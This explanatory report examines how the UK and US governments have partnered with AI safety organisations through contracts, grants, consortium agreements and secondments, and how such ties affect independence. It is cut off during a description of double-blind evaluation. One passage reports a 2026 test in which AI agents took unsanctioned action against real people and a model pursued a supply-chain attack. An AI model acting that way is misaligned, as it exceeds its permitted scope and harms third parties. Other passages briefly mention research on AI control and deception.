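# Government partnerships with AI safety organisations: what they have been, what they are for, and how they can be captured

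## What counts as a partnership between a government and an AI safety organisation?

Governments began to work with AI safety organisations in 2023 because they had to judge AI systems that almost nobody on their own staff understood. An AI safety organisation is a non-profit that researches or tests whether advanced AI could cause serious harm, such as by helping with weapons or cyberattacks or by escaping its operators' control. These organisations employed some of the few people outside the AI companies who knew how to run such tests. Since then, governments have given them advisory seats, borrowed their staff, funded their research and bought their tests.

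In June 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, as the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported. He had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to take the job. The Taskforce was a new team inside the department, set up to build this expertise. After eleven weeks it claimed more than 50 years of combined experience, with recruits from AI companies and safety groups, though combined years are a rough measure, since ten people with five years each would reach 50. One reason it gave for bringing in outsiders was that, without a neutral third party, the AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

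Each party holds something that the others lack. The AI developer builds the model and controls access to it. Companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can stop using them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The public body has money, official standing and secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattack that is needed to test properly for some dangers. The safety group has methods and people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit called ARC Evals until late 2023, became known for testing individual models before release. It has since tried assessing how AI companies use their own systems internally. METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising than one-off checks at a model's public launch, at least for the risk that AI systems pursue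 aims their makers did not intend.

### What an evaluation is

Most of these partnerships concern evaluations. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties: what it can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it might affect society or escape human control.

*Our Research Agenda* describes how the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, tests models for cyber risk. Staff first work out with security agencies how an attacker could use a model to do serious harm. They then list the abilities the model would need, write tasks of rising difficulty to test for them, and run the model through those tasks. The institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests when it published the agenda. Automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so experts also work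 with it by hand to see how much useful help they can get. The tests for ordinary crime were simpler. Staff collected requests for criminal help, such as help with embezzlement, reworded them many times and put them to several models. Another AI model then graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one.

A successful attack in such a test proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one doesn't prove that it lacks it, since the testers may only have asked badly. DSIT said from the start that its institute would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Scoring can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether, say, an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a huge mistake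 it made while booking. Because someone has to interpret the results, it matters who employs that person.

### The legal forms

Seven legal forms cover nearly all of these arrangements. Their usual terms follow, ordered from the loosest tie to the closest, though any single agreement can differ.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory seat | The government pays a fee or expenses, or nobody pays | The government keeps the advice; advisers keep their own research | The adviser, except on confidential matters | The minister or the adviser, at any time |
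| Consortium membership | Each member bears its own costs | The membership agreement divides them | The public body, with members under limits | Either side, on notice |
| Research agreement | Each side bears its own costs | Each side owns its own staff's inventions; the government gets a licence | Both, usually after seeing each other's drafts | Either side, on notice |
| Grant | The government | The recipient, often with a licence to the government | The recipient, often after telling the funder | The government, if the recipient breaks the terms or money runs out |
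| Contract | The government | The government, or the supplier with a broad licence to the government | The government; the supplier usually needs consent | The government, usually on notice |
| Secondment | The home organisation, the government or both | The government | The government | Either organisation, on notice |
| Role given by law | The state or the regulated company, as the law provides | As the law provides | As the law provides | The legislature |

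An advisory seat carries light duties but can still tie a government to an organisation. The first board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce included a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team was then one of the Taskforce's partners. The Taskforce applied its department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and rules on jobs after public service to all its appointments.

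Consortium membership looks just as loose, but its terms on public speech can be strict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, runs an AI consortium for any organisation that can contribute expertise, data, models or products. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated July 2026, each member normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the US legal form for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The agreement must name every individual who takes part, even informally. Members may describe the consortium in public only by using a paragraph NIST has written, and they may reshare news about it only if NIST published it first. NIST also asks members to submit drafts of any outside pieces, such as op-eds, for clearance, and does not expressly limit this request to pieces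 about the consortium. NIST may intend that limit, since the neighbouring rules all concern the consortium's publicity, but a safety group that also criticises federal AI policy would want it confirmed in writing.

A CRADA can also have just two parties. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes one with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing across organisations that cannot show each other their data. The joint research concerns how to test a model when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and premises to a CRADA, but not give its partner money. A safety group that signs one therefore gains access and standing but needs another source of funding for salaries.

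Grants and contracts both provide money, but they differ in who decides what work to do. Grant applicants propose their own work within a theme. The British institute's Challenge Fund, listed on the government notice service Contracts Finder (2025), offered grants to experts anywhere in the world who could fill gaps in the institute's priority research areas. Under a contract, the ministry specifies the work and pays for it. A notice on Find a Tender, another official service, lists a £5 million contract for research and evaluations to support the institute. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a commercial tracker's copy of the award, lists the supplier as Rethink Priorities UK Ltd, the British arm of a non-profit research group.

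A ministry can also choose a supplier without competition, through a direct award. One listed in Contracts Finder (2024) was worth £293,151 and covered twelve weeks of cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice at the institute. Direct award suits a government in a hurry in a field with few suppliers, but it gives rivals no chance to show that they could do the work better or more cheaply. It is also hard to judge a supplier's independence from the price, because the contract's clauses determine whether the supplier may publish an awkward finding.

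A secondment, the temporary posting of one organisation's employee to another, may cost less than any of these contracts and still bring the two sides closer. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, were seconded to the British Taskforce in 2023 to help design tests of AI's social effects. Secondees work under government managers, see what the staff see, and then take what they have learned back to their own organisations.

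The tie is closest when a statute gives outside experts a role, for instance by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor or by giving a panel of scientists the right to alert a regulator. A minister who dislikes the experts' findings then cannot end their role by letting a contract lapse. An individual auditor can still resign or lose its approval, but the role remains until the legislature removes it.

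### The institutes and their names

The British and US bodies that sign most of these agreements have changed their names several times. In Britain, the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September that year and the AI Safety Institute in November. DSIT said at the time that the institute would be permanent, and promised to continue its annual funding to the end of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which is also shortened to UK AISI.

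In November 2023, the US Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the department promised to draw on outside expertise, including that of civil society. NIST launched the consortium alongside the institute. On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the headline of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium.

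In September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, which reports a similar change at the Pentagon. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling the testing centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI.

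The US institute's mission changed along with its name. The Commerce Department founded it to lead the government's efforts on AI safety and trust. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, and lists guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad as one of its tasks. The centre still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and it can still sign voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's by the Associated Press's count.

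### Conflict of interest, lost independence and capture

Critics make several different complaints about these partnerships, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a ministry hires a non-profit, Lantern, to test a chatbot from a company, Corvid (both are invented).

A conflict of interest is a private tie that could sway a public or professional judgement, whether or not it does. Lantern's head of testing owns Corvid shares from an old job there, so she has a conflict of interest from the day the test begins, even if the report is flawless. A critic can prove the conflict from the share register alone. The head of testing can disclose the shares, sell them or hand the test to a colleague.

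Independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, reach a finding and make it known without permission from anyone the finding could hurt. Lantern could lose its independence even if the head of testing sold her shares and nobody there stood to gain from Corvid. Suppose the ministry supplies four-fifths of Lantern's income, and the contract lets officials veto publication. Lantern finds that the chatbot gives usable help with an attack on a power grid. The minister, who has just welcomed Corvid's new data centre, forbids publication of the finding, and Lantern keeps quiet to keep the contract. Without the suppressed finding, the veto clause and the ministry's share of Lantern's income would show only that Lantern could lose its independence, not that it had.

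Regulatory capture happens when a special interest steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Corvid's lobbyists, for example, might persuade the ministry to accept a short test for every chatbot on the market, one that leaves out the power grid and that Corvid is certain to pass. This would be capture if their pressure caused the change and the public ended up less protected. Lantern could also capture the ministry, by persuading officials to make its own test compulsory when better and cheaper ones existed, so that the rule brought it income. Both kinds of capture are hard to prove because a critic must show that the public lost out and that the special interest caused the loss. Political scientists have long argued over how to do that.

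The shares alone therefore do not establish capture. The minister's veto is not regulatory capture in itself either, because it lets the state influence the group. Co-optation is the absorption of an outside group into an official body's work in a way that weakens its freedom to criticise, and it is the better word if Lantern's place in the ministry's work has that effect.

### Where the category ends

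An agreement between a government and an AI company is not a partnership with a safety organisation, even when it concerns safety. For example, in May 2026 NIST announced agreements that let CAISI test developers' models before public release. Such agreements affect non-profits that test models for a government, because those groups need access to the models, but no safety organisation is a party to them.

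A "partner" can also be a commercial supplier. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, from the British technology trade body techUK, lists ARC Evals and other non-profits as 2023 partners alongside firms such as Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity consultancy, and Faculty, an AI company. Faculty later won the £298,630 contract described in DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), for work on how attackers might defeat AI safeguards. Such a firm may do the same work as a non-profit, but it also has to earn money for its owners and satisfy other customers, so its record is weak evidence about how public money affects a charity.

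Some non-profits are borderline cases. RAND is a general policy research institute that is decades older than the AI safety field, and OpenMined builds privacy software. Their work for a government counts as a partnership here when it is testing for serious harm from advanced AI, but not otherwise. A permanent hire does not count, because a safety group has no further claim on a researcher's time once she leaves for a civil service post, though she may well keep her friends from the group and her views.

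## What has the British government arranged with safety groups?

Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had announced £100 million for an expert AI taskforce, while the department that housed it still employed only one frontier AI researcher. The team, called the Frontier AI Taskforce, planned to present research at the first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became the taskforce's chair in June, began hiring researchers and signing up outside organisations at the same time.

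The Frontier AI Taskforce found it hard to hire researchers. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, Hogarth wrote that the government could not match AI companies' pay and that the prestige of the leading labs also drew researchers away. Partner organisations could help without their staff taking civil service salaries. After 18 weeks, Hogarth counted 11 partners and a team with 150 years of combined research experience, three times as much as in early September.

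### The 11 partners

Seven of the 11 were non-profits. ARC Evals, now METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, to find out whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Its job for the Frontier AI Taskforce was to assess the dangers of models slightly more capable than any that then existed. The Taskforce expected help with this from a team at RAND and from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may work against their operators. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, worked on the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenMined was to build software to help governments and research groups do safety research together. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, and his team were to connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit. The Collective Intelligence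 Project seconded its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang.

The other four were firms. Trail of Bits studied how frontier AI could affect cybersecurity, under Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The Taskforce added three more firms in October, and *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023) describes their tasks. Advai, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, was to find the vulnerabilities of frontier models. Faculty was to measure how far a language model could help a novice do harm, and how that help might grow with later models. Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy in biology and biodefence, studied whether language models could speed up progress in the life sciences. Faculty had already worked for the government for nearly a decade, on projects such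 as an early warning system for Covid-19.

The Taskforce used "partner" loosely when it counted 11. In September it wrote only that it would be "engaging with" Redwood and RAND, but seven weeks later it counted both as partners. Its successor, the AI Security Institute, lists four partnerships announced in September and six more by the end of October, for a total of ten. Some partners had paid contracts and one lent the Taskforce its founders, but others may have done little more than talk to the team.

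The Taskforce also recruited longer-term staff from safety groups. Its early recruits included researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both Taskforce partners, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. The Taskforce did not name these recruits or say whether they kept any ties to their previous employers. It was more open about senior appointments. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post at Oxford. Rumman Chowdhury was still chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI systems, when she began working with the team.

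For the summit, the Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse of AI, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Faculty had been doing research on misuse, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project on social harm, and Apollo on loss of control. So the partners probably influenced both which dangers visiting ministers saw and how the government tested for them.

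### Whom DSIT paid in the first year

The Taskforce's department, DSIT, bought most of this early work without competition. In *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), DSIT stated that only Trail of Bits could supply the service "owing to technical reasons". It used the same sentence for Faculty in *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) and for Gryphon in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). It gave the same reason for awarding contracts to the non-profit Rethink Priorities in *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), to Turing Innovations in *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), and, according to Find a Tender, to FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI for biology. DSIT received one bid for each contract. It credited Trail of Bits and Faculty with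 "a unique capability" but did not describe it.

The 2023 contracts seem to have been timed around the summit. The largest Trail of Bits contract ended on 30 October, two days before the summit opened (Contracts Finder, 2023), and Faculty's ended on 3 November, the day after it closed (Contracts Finder, 2023). Trail of Bits already had two shorter contracts, both recorded as call-offs, which are orders under a standing agreement with approved suppliers (DSIT, 2023; DSIT). A call-off can involve a small competition or none. Several contracts from early 2024 grew after they were signed. DSIT's *Variation to “Analysis and Research”* (2024), for example, gave Gryphon four more weeks and raised its fee by nearly half. The table gives final values.

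| Supplier | Work | Value | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits (firm) | Cyber evaluations | £164,700 | 24 July to 21 August 2023 | DSIT |
| Trail of Bits (firm) | Cyber evaluations | £88,000 | 4 to 18 September 2023 | DSIT |
| Trail of Bits (firm) | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | 18 September to 30 October 2023 | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty (firm) | AI safety research | £487,325 | 5 September to 3 November 2023 | Contracts Finder |
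| FutureHouse (non-profit) | Biology tests in which the model can use tools | £235,084 | From 18 January 2024 | Find a Tender |
| Gryphon Scientific (firm) | Analysis and research | £392,487 | 23 January to 8 April 2024 | DSIT |
| Pattern Labs (firm) | Cyber evaluations, safeguards and advice | £293,151 | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities (non-profit) | Sets of test tasks | £155,012 | From 15 February 2024 | DSIT |
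| Turing Innovations (company owned by a charity, the Alan Turing Institute) | Attacks on models by human experts | £160,750 | From 12 March 2024 | DSIT |

These nine contracts add up to about £2.4 million, of which commercial firms received roughly £1.8 million. No contract notice from 2023 is known for ARC Evals, Apollo Research or RAND. They may have worked unpaid, held contracts too small to attract notice, or received money through another organisation. On this evidence, the early partnerships gave the best-known safety groups influence and standing, but perhaps not much public money.

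In mid-2024, DSIT invited bids for automated tests of models' chemistry and biology skills and received four. The consultancy Deloitte won the contract, worth £400,000, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The four bids cast some doubt on DSIT's claims in January that it had found only one possible supplier for FutureHouse's biology tests and only one for Gryphon's research. However, the tasks weren't identical, and the market may have grown in the meantime. A supplier that had already done one job also had an advantage in winning the next. Later in 2024, Pattern Labs won a further contract of nearly £500,000 to study new attacks on frontier models and defences against them, PublicTechnology reported. In early 2026, the institute was still publishing cyber research with the firm, by then called Irregular.

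### Money that passes through other hands

From the autumn of 2024 the institute gave larger sums to intermediaries, which makes it harder to find out who did the work. On 21 October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to run a fund for buying evaluations from outsiders. The institute wanted many more tests of dangerous capabilities, and was also researching how models refuse harmful requests and how users get round those refusals. The contract ended on 31 March 2025. DSIT (2025) put its final value at £2.3 million, after advertising a range of up to £5.3 million.

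DSIT did not say how much of the £2.3 million was Smarter Society's fee or who received money from the fund. It published the notice on 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract ended. The institute opened a public bounty for new evaluations two weeks after hiring the company, and the fund may have paid for it. The company won the contract through a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers that new suppliers can join. Buyers can choose a supplier from such a list directly or through a small competition, and DSIT did not say which happened here.

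Capgemini, a large consulting and technology firm, had a similar role. In December 2024 DSIT chose it as a "Strategic Business Partner" to support the institute as it contracted partners to develop evaluations. DSIT (2025) valued this contract at £1,875,000 for a little over three months. Safety groups may have received some of the money these two companies handled, but nobody could tell from the award notices.

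The same difficulty affects the biggest contract, worth £5 million, for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT concluded it with Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025, and the official award notice on Find a Tender lists no other supplier. The contract was not divided into lots, and DSIT stated that it had not gone to a group of companies. DSIT had first estimated its value at £2.5 million and gave no reason for the increase.

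This award was competitive, even though DSIT filed it under awards made without a public call for competition. DSIT ordered the work through a purchasing list for AI services and received 18 bids, by far the most for any contract described here. Small or medium-sized organisations submitted 13 of them. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the score, price for 20 and social value (wider benefits to society) for 10.

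Rethink Priorities may not have done the work itself. It acts as a fiscal sponsor, which means it lets smaller projects use its legal identity and handles their money and administration for a fee, while the founders keep control of what the project does. Rethink Priorities reported that its sponsored projects in 2023 included Apollo Research and Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. Apollo Research still described itself as a sponsored project on its donations page in April 2025, less than three months before the £5 million award. Apollo tests frontier models and was already a partner of the government, so it is a natural candidate to have done the work under this contract, and perhaps under the one of February 2024.

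That evidence is circumstantial, and some of it points the other way. Apollo is best known for tests of deception, whereas the contract's title concerns cyber and autonomous capabilities, and Rethink Priorities had other AI projects. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* now lists both Apollo and Epoch as former projects, so the contract may have stayed with the sponsor or moved with the team. The AI Security Institute has also funded Epoch directly or indirectly. The institute says it paid for interviews with AI researchers about the automation of their own work. Searching the procurement notices only for the names of safety groups will probably undercount what they have received.

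### The International AI Safety Report

The institute runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sat on the Taskforce's first advisory board, chairs the report. For the 2025/2026 edition, DSIT gave a £720,000 contract to Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded, without inviting other bids. The contract was to recruit and employ the specialist writers, designers, language reviewers and proofreaders.

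DSIT set out its reasons in *International Resource* (2025). The British technology secretary had appointed Bengio as chair and agreed to extend his term by 12 months. He settles the report's scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and manages the drafting. The writers therefore had to answer to him, and DSIT argued that only a contract with "Yoshua's organisation" could create that direct link. It added that Mila had the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and had helped deliver the two earlier editions.

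The continuity argument is reasonable, since changing the employer between editions would have taken time. The accountability argument is weaker. Another university or research body could have hired the writers under contracts that made them answer to Bengio. DSIT's reasoning is also circular, because a minister chose the chair, and that choice then ruled out every supplier except the chair's own institute. Bengio's role at Mila later changed. DSIT's April 2025 notice called him Mila's director, but by November he was its scientific adviser and the scientific director of LawZero, another organisation, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

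None of this proves that Mila gave poor value or that DSIT influenced the text. The department recorded that it had prepared a conflicts of interest assessment, but didn't include it in the notice. Its award notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025), gives planned dates of 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

### Outside reviewers and critical infrastructure

In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that assesses how AI developers manage risk, £63,542.92 to review the institute's own methods of risk assessment. The only justification in DSIT's notice, *Justification* (2025), is a single phrase about the absence of competition for a technical reason. A group that hopes for more work has some reason to be lenient when it reviews a client, and readers would need to see the review to know whether SaferAI was.

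In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it relies on). SaferAI's review concerned how the institute assesses risk, which may not include how securely it runs its tests, but the incident shows that government evaluators need outside scrutiny, just as the companies they test do.

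DSIT hired RAND Europe, the European arm of RAND, to develop ways for departments and regulators to spot and monitor the risks that arise as critical infrastructure comes to depend on advanced AI. DSIT (2026) valued the contract at £348,959, for work from 5 January to 6 July 2026. DSIT again ordered the work through a purchasing system, and did not say how many bids it received. The work resembles RAND's usual policy research more than model testing.

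### Grants, and the companies that help pay for them

The institute has run three main grant programmes. The first, Systemic Safety Grants, began in October 2024 and funded research on making society more resilient to AI. Researchers in universities, industry and civil society could apply for up to £200,000 each. The institute announced 20 awards in April 2025, so the programme cost at most £4 million if every grant stayed within the limit.

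The Challenge Fund offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, and applicants could propose ideas outside the institute's priority areas. According to DIGIT, non-profits and individual researchers could apply if they had clear, tangible solutions to security problems. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, and the planned start date was 1 April 2026. DSIT's Contracts Finder notice, last edited in October 2025, listed no recipients.

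Much larger grants came from the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. It opened in 2025 with more than £15 million and offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams from any country could apply, subject to background checks. The organisers wanted proposals from fields as different as cryptography and cognitive science. Successful applicants could also get cloud computing credits, venture capital investment and help from the institute's researchers.

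By 19 February 2026 the Alignment Project had chosen 60 projects, and new partners had raised its total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, more than twice the largest grant under the two other programmes.

AI companies co-fund this programme. Its backers at launch included Anthropic, whose models the institute tests; Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of high-risk research. A safety group that avoids money from AI companies could therefore accept a government grant and find that a developer had paid for part of it.

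Pooling the money may still protect researchers better than a direct grant from Anthropic would, because no single company can then stop a project's funding. The degree of protection depends on who chooses the projects. The coalition of funders reserved the right to consider projects above £1 million, which suggests that it had some say in the largest awards. If a company could also veto smaller awards, the recipients would have less independence than the government's name on the programme implies.

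### The institute's partners by late 2026

The AI Security Institute now has its own researchers, so it depends less on safety groups for basic expertise than the Taskforce did in 2023. In 2026 it described itself as a research organisation inside DSIT that tests leading models before release, informs policymakers and funds outside research, and said it had more than £15 million for grants.

The new partners the institute has named publicly are mostly companies and other governments. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, then announced partnerships with ElevenLabs, which makes voice AI, in February 2026 and with Microsoft in May. The Microsoft partnership covers testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and researching how society can cope with AI's effects. Agreements with the Australian AI Safety Institute and the German government followed in May and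 June. In October the institute promised to develop technical best practice for frontier AI companies together with "industry and others".

Non-profits are still involved, but now mainly as suppliers and grant applicants. This weakens their bargaining position, because the institute can replace one bidder with another. The £5 million contract drew 18 bids, whereas in 2023 the institute had few alternatives.

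### The terms that remain unpublished

Most of the notices omit the clauses that matter most to a group's independence, such as those on who owns the results and whether the supplier may publish them. Some contract documents are public, though. PublicTechnology quoted from Pattern Labs' agreement, and DSIT attached the order form, labelled as redacted, to its notice about Faculty's survey of AI safeguards. DSIT was more open with grant applicants and published the standard terms for international grants with the Challenge Fund's application pack, so groups could read the conditions before applying.

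Secondments leave fewer records, because a government can borrow staff without buying anything. The Taskforce named Siddarth and Huang but did not report who paid their salaries, how long they would stay or what they could later write about their work there.

A count of charities or small firms based only on the classifications in DSIT's notices would be wrong. DSIT classed Trail of Bits as a small or medium-sized business in its notice for July 2023 but not in those for September. It also marked the Challenge Fund as unsuitable for voluntary organisations and social enterprises, although the government had invited non-profits to apply.

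## What have US federal and state authorities arranged with safety groups?

The US government has worked with safety groups mostly without paying them. Its largest arrangement, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, brought together hundreds of organisations to work out how to test AI, and each member covered its own costs. The American record consists mainly of membership lists and announcements, so it is easier to find out who took part than what they did. Britain's contract notices at least give a price, a supplier and a date.

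### How a group joined the Consortium

NIST announced the Consortium on 2 November 2023, the second day of the British summit. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the agency asked interested organisations for a letter describing the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and the products or data they would use. It warned that it would not treat anything in the letters as confidential, and promised to pick members first come, first served from the organisations that sent complete letters.

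NIST reported receiving more than 600 letters by the deadline of 15 January 2024, and on 8 February the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 members. The first-come rule left officials little room to favour friends or shut out critics. NIST kept the rule when it reopened membership in 2026, but it now also screens every applicant under internal procedures that its published guidance does not describe.

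Each new member signed a CRADA. Congress set the basic rules for these agreements in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, which NIST cited as its authority. If a federal employee makes an invention during the joint work, the partner can usually choose an exclusive licence to use it in an agreed field, while the government keeps a free licence for its own purposes. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that a partner has given it, and it can withhold some commercially valuable results of the joint work from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years.

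These rules suit a company that wants to work with a federal laboratory without giving its secrets to rivals. A safety group has few trade secrets and usually wants to publish, so it benefits less from the confidentiality rules than the developers in the same consortium do.

NIST expected members to bring technical expertise in at least one of 17 areas, which ranged from AI safety and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also offer infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers and workshops. A small non-profit presumably contributed mostly its researchers' time. In return, NIST offered a forum for sharing information, joint research projects and the chance to assess test systems and prototypes.

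### Which safety groups belonged

NIST (2024) named METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety among the first members. All five had been partners of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce a few months earlier. NIST also named SaferAI, the Paris group that later reviewed the British institute's methods; FAR AI, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems; and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group.

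All eight were still on the list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. By then the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and The Future Society, a policy non-profit, had also joined. So the best-known safety groups haven't left the Consortium, despite its new name and the rewriting of its terms in 2025.

The Consortium as a whole has shrunk. It had more than 290 members in December 2024, but the October 2026 list has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. Among the first members now missing are SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, are also missing. The list doesn't show why members left. Some may have objected to the new terms, while others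 may have lost interest or not returned the amendment that existing members have to sign.

Banks, arms manufacturers, universities, law firms and retailers' associations far outnumber safety groups on either list. The members also include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, whose models several of the safety groups study. A safety group can raise an awkward point about testing in front of these companies, but it has no special standing.

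### What the Consortium produced

NIST gave the Consortium nine tasks in 2023. The ones closest to the safety groups' work were to develop red-teaming methods and benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm. Others covered labelling digital content, workforce skills and how people make sense of AI.

During 2024, consortium members met online and worked in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red teaming, and model safety and security. They first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. A research institute led jointly by George Washington University and Maryland hosted the meeting, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium*.

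At that meeting, members presented a template for organisations to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. They also presented research on evaluating whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, which covered how to measure what the model can do, describe the likely attacker, and design the test. Another presentation covered safeguards for models that companies offer as an online service.

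These are useful subjects, but NIST's summary doesn't identify which members did the work, so readers can't tell whether METR or RAND shaped the biology research or only listened to it. The founding notice had promised that the work would be "open and transparent". *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, a 2026 article on the trade news site FedScoop, reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the Consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, because the founding notice listed the goals and NIST did summarise the December meeting, but the record is still thin for a body with nearly 300 members.

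### Does it still operate?

The Consortium still exists, but it is less clear how much it does. In December 2024 NIST expected to take new applications during 2025, but it didn't reopen applications until 29 May 2026, when it also renamed the Consortium. NIST (2026) described the research activities as "ongoing" in its official notice that day. Two months later, NIST wrote in answers to members' questions that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had stopped or slowed down.

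NIST said when it announced the change that six task groups would do the new work. The group on chemical and biological security restarts an earlier one and is probably the closest to what safety groups do. Another will look for gaps in the science of evaluation. A third will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then hands to the private bodies that set them. Two more will cover documentation and the annotation of AI risks. The sixth works with IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.

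Safety groups can still do serious work under these headings. Finding out when a model leaks secrets is a safety question even if the immediate customer is an intelligence agency. But NIST now describes the Consortium's focus as measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. A safety group whose tests gave a reason not to adopt a system would be working somewhat against that purpose. The updated member list shows that organisations have signed up, but not whether the task groups have met or finished anything.

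### CAISI and OpenMined

OpenMined, which is on neither membership list, has a separate CRADA with CAISI. NIST announced the agreement on 27 March 2026, and it is meant for tests in which both the developer and the evaluator have information to keep confidential.

Suppose a government has written 500 questions to find out whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If officials send the questions to the company's servers, the company could read them and train its next model to do well on them, and leaked questions could help an attacker. If the company hands over its model instead, it risks losing a file that was very expensive to produce. Normally one side has to accept its risk. In a double-blind evaluation, the company never sees the questions and the government never gets the model.

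OpenMined has been building PySyft, its software for such problems, since 2017. A double-blind test with this kind of software could work as follows.

1. The company and the government each keep their secret on a machine they control, and each gives the other a harmless imitation in the same format, such as a small public model and a few made-up questions.
2. The evaluator writes the test program and tries it out on the imitations.
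3. Both sides read the program. Each checks that it will not copy out the secret material, and either can refuse to run it.
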